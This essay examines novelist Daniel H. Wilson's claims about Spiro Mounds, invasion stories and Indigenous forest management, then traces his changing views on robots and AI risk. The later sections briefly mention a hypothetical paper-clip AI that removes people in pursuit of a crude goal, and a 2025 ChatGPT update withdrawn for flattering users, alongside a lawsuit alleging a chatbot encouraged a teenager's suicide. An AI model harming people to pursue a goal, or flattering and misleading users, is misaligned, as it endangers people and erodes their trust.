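Wilson told Science Friday that the mound builders left these ruins "thousands and thousands of years ago", and that many modern tribes, including the Cherokee, came from their civilization. That is too early for Spiro. Dennis Peterson, the archaeologist who runs the site, told Cowboys & Indians that its people lived there from about 800 to 1500 AD. *Spiro Mounds*, by Wyckoff and Peterson, dates the mound builders of North America to about 900 to 1500. Wilson's date better fits some other mounds, such as those at Watson Brake in Louisiana, which people were building more than 5,000 years ago.

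He is closer to the evidence on ancestry. *Tribal site continues to inspire and educate* (2022) quotes two scholars of the site, Singleton and Reilly, who include the Cherokee in a long list of peoples whose ancestors made the objects found at Spiro. But archaeologists usually connect the people who lived there with the Caddo and the Wichita. The engraved conch shells from the mounds record Caddo history and creation stories, according to 405 Magazine's *Uncovering Hidden Civilization In Plain Sight*. A museum in Oklahoma City worked with the Caddo Nation and the Wichita and Affiliated Tribes on a major Spiro exhibition in 2021, Southwest Ledger's *Mississippian Mound culture links sites in Illinois, Oklahoma* reported.

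The Cherokee came to the Spiro area centuries after the mound builders had left. Their sacred mound, Kituwha, is in North Carolina. In *Cherokee Holy of Holies*, Curry (2002) describes a man who grew up in Oklahoma hearing from his Cherokee grandmother that their people were born in the valley around it. The Spiro mounds stand south of the Arkansas River, in the Choctaw Nation, although the publisher places the novel in "the heart of the Cherokee Nation". The Cherokee reservation begins on the other bank. Wilson told Marshall that the mounds predate the Cherokee. Yet in the novel Jim and Tawny have visions there of people from their ancestral past, and a Caddo reader might reasonably ask whose ancestors these people are.

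Wilson has also said in several interviews that the mounds are laid out in the shape of the Pleiades, a star cluster also called the Seven Sisters. He uses this to connect the mounds with the Cherokee story of Star Woman. In his telling, she came down from the Seven Sisters carrying the Cherokee people, then broke open, and the first human stepped out. The story had always felt to him like Native science fiction, and it gave him the backstory for the novel.

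The layout is doubtful, since Spiro's twelve mounds do not obviously match seven stars. 405 Magazine describes a different connection with the sky, in which the mounds line up with the sun at the equinoxes, so people could use them as a calendar. Wilson's Star Woman story is also only one of several Cherokee traditions about origins and the stars, and a novelist can choose among them. In James Mooney's *Myths of the Cherokee* (1900), the Pleiades are boys who danced until they rose into the sky, so the journey goes the other way.

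### Invasion stories as memories of colonization

Wilson has made the same argument about alien invasion stories in most of his interviews about the novel. It has four steps:

1. In a typical invasion story, aliens come to take land, water and other resources, to enslave people, to destroy their culture or to control their bodies.
2. Colonizers did much the same to Indigenous peoples all over the world.
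3. The stories are therefore "thinly veiled fear projections", in which people look into space and see their own history.
4. Fear of first contact rests on this assumption, so people with a different attitude to the unknown need not share it.

*The War of the Worlds* (1898), the book that founded the genre, strongly supports the third step. In the first chapter, H. G. Wells compares the Martian invasion to the extermination of the Tasmanians by European settlers, and asks whether his readers can complain if Martians behave in the same spirit. The argument was also familiar before Wilson made it. An essay excerpted in *Indigenous Science Fiction narratives* (2015) argues that it was no coincidence that Western science fiction developed during an age of imperial expansion, and quotes the novelist Nalo Hopkinson on how writers of colour retell stories of colonization from the side of the colonized.

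But colonization doesn't explain every invasion story. Wilson's examples include *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, which critics usually connect with 1950s American fears of communism or conformity. And many first-contact stories, such as *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, involve no invasion.

The fourth step is the weakest, because fear that comes from history may still be justified. History is the best evidence anyone has of what happens when a much more powerful people arrives, and Indigenous peoples have more reason than most to expect the worst. Wilson told Marshall that "we don't have to be afraid", but in his own plot monsters appear and people die. His point that fear makes people act too soon is easier to defend. Gavin wants to attack something he doesn't understand, while Jim's patience gives the characters more options.

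### Forests as technology

Wilson also wanted to introduce readers to what he calls Indigenous technology, meaning methods, such as managed forests, designed for balance in one place rather than growth everywhere. Indigenous people had shaped the forests of the East Coast with farming and forestry techniques over hundreds or thousands of years. The first settlers, he told Science Friday, compared these forests to the Garden of Eden and thought them wasted on the "primitive" people who lived there. Settlers didn't see the techniques as technology because they judged technology by how many millions of people it could feed, and by that measure they looked inefficient. The people who managed the forests aimed to keep a certain number of people alive in the same place for a very long time.

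He added in Scientific American that such methods may not work outside a particular forest, whereas Western science prefers principles that apply anywhere. He accordingly designed the novel's alien entity to belong to a specific place and act through its surroundings, in ways that people used to Western tools don't recognize.

Researchers disagree about how much Indigenous people shaped the eastern forests. William Denevan argued in *The Pristine Myth* (1992) that by 1492 they had altered much of the landscape of the Americas, and that the "wilderness" of later accounts had partly grown back after epidemics killed most of them. Abrams and Nowacki (2008) argued that burning and planting helped oaks, hickories and other nut trees dominate much of the eastern United States. Oswald, Foster and colleagues (2020) disagreed, at least about southern New England, where they studied pollen and charcoal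 in lake mud and found little sign of widespread clearing or frequent fire before Europeans arrived. Critics replied that light burning near villages might leave little trace in a lake. Wilson's claim is much more certain for land around settlements and fields than for whole forests.

His account of the settlers' mistake is also too generous, because some of them knew that people managed the land. Thomas Morton, an English colonist in Massachusetts, wrote in 1637 that Native people burned the country twice a year, and that this kept it open and pleasant. Colonists also had a motive for calling land unused, because that made it easier to justify taking it.

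The contrast between growth and balance has exceptions too. Farmers in Mexico domesticated maize, and Indigenous peoples then adapted it to climates as far north as Canada, so at least one Indigenous technology spread widely and fed large populations. Spiro doesn't fit the contrast neatly either. Peterson told Cowboys & Indians that its people came to lead a confederation of more than 60 tribes and 6 million people and directly controlled almost all of what is now the United States. Few archaeologists would claim that much, but copper and shells did reach Spiro from hundreds of miles away. Its people eventually abandoned the site, for reasons that Wyckoff and Peterson still call a mystery.

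## What has he said about the dangers of robots and AI, and how has it changed?

Wilson was once less critical of technology built for growth. In 2011, he promoted *Robopocalypse*, his novel about murderous machines, in a question-and-answer piece on Marshal Zeringue's blog. He gave his "professional opinion" there that robots were not going to rise up and slaughter humankind. He thought that stories of a robot uprising express people's fear of their "near total dependence on technology for survival". Billions of people are alive thanks to infrastructure that earlier generations built, and he asked how they would survive if it disappeared or turned on them.

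This may explain why the stories appeal to people, but it doesn't show whether they should worry. People who depend on machines for food and transport are in trouble if the machines fail. Wilson ruled out an actual uprising for different reasons.

### Why he wasn't worried

Lightspeed asked him about the Singularity Institute, a small organization that worked on what people then called friendly AI, which meant ensuring that a superintelligent AI would not harm people. The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and keep improving. Wilson said he wasn't worried about it "happening anytime soon". He found friendly AI philosophically interesting but didn't think people should devote much practical thought to it.

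He also doubted that a superhuman AI would care enough about people to want them dead. He discussed this in his 2012 interview with Danaylov, *We Can't Win Against Technology, We Are Technology!*, and had already told Lightspeed that the usual assumption was a kind of human narcissism. That is a fair criticism of the *Terminator* films, but a machine can harm people without being interested in them. In Newcomer's 2023 podcast episode *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*, the hosts gave the standard example before Wilson joined them: a very capable program whose only goal is to make paper clips removes people because they get in the way. Wilson came close to accepting this later in the episode. He called Skynet, the AI in *Terminator*, a boring villain, then added that it would be fairly realistic if somebody had simply programmed a computer with such a crude goal.

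### A razor and a robot on the street

In 2011, Wilson was concerned about the safety of ordinary autonomous machines. He explained why to Lightspeed by comparing a razor with a humanoid robot. The razor's designer knows that people will use it to shave in the bathroom, and can plan for the accidents that might happen there. A humanoid robot walking down a street could meet almost anything, so its designers can't plan for every dangerous situation.

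If the situations a robot might face differ in only 30 yes-or-no respects (ice or no ice, a child nearby or not), there are $2^{30}$ of them, more than a billion. Nobody can test it in each one, so it has to behave safely in some that its designers never considered.

Wilson still regarded robot safety as a job for engineers. In 2014 he told The World that it was "more of a consumer product design problem", like working out all the ways people might kill themselves with a toaster, except that a robot also moves and makes decisions. He enjoyed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, because they make readers think about ethics, but he thought roboticists' real problems were more mundane.

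An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 fits his argument well. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

Wilson told Lightspeed that such accidents also make it hard to know whom to blame. The passenger did nothing, the engineers did not foresee the situation, and punishing the machine would be pointless. The question is more serious for weapons. In a 2011 interview with Roell, *The best books on Robotics*, Wilson recommended *Wired for War*, in which Peter Singer asks whether a human should have to push the button and take responsibility when a machine kills. Wilson did not answer the question himself. In 2023 he told Newcomer that the courts were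 using existing law to work out who is to blame for car crashes.

His other early concern was how lifelike robots affect the people around them. He told Lightspeed that children who abuse robot dogs that look exactly like real ones might get a skewed idea of ethics, and that their empathy might suffer. This could happen even if the robot feels nothing. Kant similarly argued that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people as well. Wilson cited no evidence that cruelty to robots carries over to living things, but his view has stayed consistent. In 2023 he said he uses "please" and "thank you" with his smart speaker to set an example for his children and himself. He also suspected that people who are used to being curt with machines are now ruder to baristas.

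### Machines that talk

Wilson was much less successful at predicting which abilities machines would gain first. In 2011 he considered conversation the hardest problem in AI, and told Lightspeed it wasn't clear that a machine would ever communicate as a person does. When a speaker says "tree", the listener fills in everything that goes with trees, and he thought a machine couldn't get all the context of being a person. He said everything else would come in time. Instead, chatbots could hold a fluent conversation years before anyone could buy a robot butler like those in his novel.

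He also told Roell that machine learning had "pretty much ripened and matured". The following year a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field changed almost completely.

In the same interview Wilson endorsed the Turing test. If people talking to a machine can't tell that it isn't human, he said, it might as well have human-level intelligence, and the rest is "philosophical mumbo jumbo". In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine and then pick the human. Participants picked the language model GPT-4.5 73% of the time. By Wilson's 2011 standard, that result should nearly settle whether GPT-4.5 has human-level intelligence.

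But when such machines arrived, he no longer judged them only by their behaviour. In 2023 he told Newcomer that ChatGPT was "just regurgitating" what it had read, though in a very smart way. He thought that a Google researcher who believed a chatbot was sentient had led it to say it was. Sentience and intelligence are separate questions, but in 2011 Wilson had seen a "pretty good case" that even a robot's display of horror was no different from a person's.

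By May 2026, Wilson was telling Science Friday that language models had "near-human intelligence". As a robotics student, he had been annoyed by the psychologists in Asimov's stories who repair robots by talking to them, because real roboticists wrote programs. He joked that Asimov had the last laugh, since prompt engineers now have to get good work from language models by talking to them.

Wilson had made a version of the joke to Newcomer in 2023 and explained the reason behind it. He said a neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical weights that make no sense to a human reader, so an engineer can't simply find the faulty line and correct it. This slightly overstates the problem, since researchers can now identify and alter some of what happens inside a network, but most users do have to rely on persuasion.

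### Was he right about superhuman AI?

Wilson's 2011 remark about the Singularity included no date, so it is hard to test. Fifteen years later, forecasters disagree about how soon it might come. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, gave his estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

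If Erdil is right, "not anytime soon" was reasonable in 2011. If the AI Futures Project is right, it was still true for about 16 years, but people had only those years to do the work Wilson advised them not to bother with. His conclusion therefore depends on both how long that work takes and when superhuman AI arrives, but he discussed only when it would arrive.

Newcomer opened the 2023 episode with a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that illustrates the difficulty. A flock of sparrows searches for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helpful owl, while two or three birds stay behind to work out how to tame one. They find this extremely hard without an owl to practise on. This partly supports Wilson, since researchers in 2011 had no advanced AI to experiment with. But the flock could return with an egg at any time, even if the birds who stayed behind still don't know how to tame an owl.

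Wilson can reply that near-term safety was a real problem no matter when superhuman AI arrives. He called it "a very concrete problem" in 2011, and the Cruise accident supports him. This is a good reason to work on safe robots, but not to neglect friendly AI, because different people can work on each. His own comparison of robots with razors also counts against separating the two problems so sharply. A robot on a street is harder to make safe than a razor because its designers can't list the situations it will face, and that is even more true of a superhuman AI.

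In 2023 Wilson still didn't expect the Singularity to come from language models. He told Newcomer that there had been no great scientific breakthrough, only faster processors and more data applied to fairly simple old algorithms, and that this looked like "a dead end". More processing power and data, he said, would produce a more convincing ChatGPT. His prediction has held up poorly, since later models also write large programs and prove new theorems.

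### From accidents to misuse

Few sources record Wilson's views on the dangers of AI between the 2014 and 2023 interviews, and they don't show when he changed his mind. He talked about robots in those years, but mostly as characters. In Maxwell's *Interview With an Author*, he discussed the machines in *The Clockwork Dynasty*, each of which must serve a single word such as "loyalty" or "truth". He thought they could still have free will, because a word can be interpreted in a thousand ways. Researchers worry about the same vagueness in instructions to real AI, but Wilson didn't make that connection. In an essay for the bookseller Powell's, he wrote that he uses robot characters to examine the human condition. After *The Andromeda Evolution* came out, the podcast Tales from the Bridge had him on to discuss advances in AI, under the jocular heading "our future robot overlords".

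By 2023 his emphasis had moved from what a machine might do by accident to what people might do with it. He told Newcomer that the danger was humanity, a "psychotic ape" that will use any technology to kill. Asked whether AI would be humanity's downfall, he recommended a Ray Bradbury story in which an automated house keeps doing household chores after a nuclear war.

He had also come to think software was harder to make safe than hardware. If a toaster electrocutes someone, the cause is obvious, but it takes years to connect a social media product with harm to children. He predicted "extremely harmful scenarios" from chatbots that tell people whatever they want to hear. That was a good prediction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, and that August the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their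 son's suicide.

His biggest fear was disinformation. He said propaganda for a mass audience normally has to use one message for everybody, whereas a language model can write a different one for each person. The evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than untailored ones. But *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that in live debates GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few facts about the person it was debating.

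Newcomer also asked about the proposal, made in an open letter that March, to pause development of the most powerful AI systems for six months. Wilson called it a nice idea but doubted it would work, because the United States doesn't "fix anything until it's broken". He thought supporters of the pause feared weapons, not the Singularity. He was wrong, since one of the letter's questions was whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

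### Writing threats for the Air Force

Wilson's contract work for Blue Horizons, an internal US Air Force think tank, was also about misuse. He told Marshall that it aims to make unconventional thinking routine, on the view that the September 11, 2001 attacks were a "failure of imagination" that somebody could have prevented by thinking of them first.

Wilson calls his work for the Air Force threat forecasting. An analyst with a security clearance briefs a science fiction author on a technology that worries the military, and the author writes a story in which someone misuses it. According to Scientific American, the ideal story is fun to read but accurate about military and technical details. Wilson presented one of his assessments at a security conference in Aspen, where he met the general whose remarks about unidentified objects in the sky helped inspire *Hole in the Sky*. He did not name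 the technology in these interviews.

Wilson sees two advantages of fiction over a technical paper. The first is that officers receive many dry reports, and a story is easier to read and remember than a hundred pages of specifications. The Canadian military had reached the same conclusion by 2005. Liptak writes in *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* that it commissioned a novella from Karl Schroeder because its scenarios were buried in massive reports. The second advantage is that a technical paper lists what a device can do, but an author also has to imagine how people will respond to it. On Science Friday, Wilson gave the example of a technology that can manipulate people because they care about their families. He offered this only as a hypothesis about why the Air Force found him useful.

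However, a threat story can be a good way to notice a danger but is a poor way to judge how likely it is. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable, because two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that even professional forecasters get this wrong. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviets would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was higher.

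The Air Force now teaches its own people to write stories about real military concerns. Air University's *Blue Horizon’s embraces Useful Fiction™* describes courses in which mid-career leaders hear from novelists, commanders and the co-writers of *Game of Thrones*, then write their own stories. Wilson has taught some classes, and joked to Newcomer that the military would rather not outsource the job to "hippies like me".

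### A wave of pessimism

Wilson has recently worried more about companies than enemies. In October 2025 he told Nautilus that his main fear was a surveillance society (*Can Embracing the Unknown Save Us From Dystopia?*, 2025). AI depends on data, so companies have a reason to put cameras in cars and on people's bodies, and he thought the profits would go to a few billionaires. In 2011 he had worried that a robot on the street might hurt someone, but now he worried that humanoid robots in public places would collect data all the time. As a protest, he suggested walking in the woods without a phone.

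When Science Friday asked in 2026 whether he was a techno-optimist, Wilson said he had been much more optimistic at 25, when he was building robots and working for large corporations. Now he was "swept up in a wave of pessimism". He thought optimism about technology reflects how much people trust companies and the government to look out for them. He still strongly supported academic science, where he had never won a grant without explaining why the work mattered to people. Companies, he said, sometimes forget that purpose.

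He still sees promise in the technology. In *Imagining the Future*, an August 2026 podcast episode from Carnegie Mellon University, he explains why today's AI is, in the university's words, "both exciting and alarming", and distinguishes technology that exploits people from technology that could make them better.

His point about trust helps explain why self-driving cars spread more slowly than he had expected. When he admitted his surprise to Newcomer, he blamed a public that panics over one death while human drivers kill far more people. A week after that episode came out, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators concluded that the company had misrepresented its accident. People had good reason to distrust the company as well as the car. But trust can't be the whole answer, because an honest company can also build a machine it fails to control, a possibility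 the friendly AI researchers were working on in 2011.
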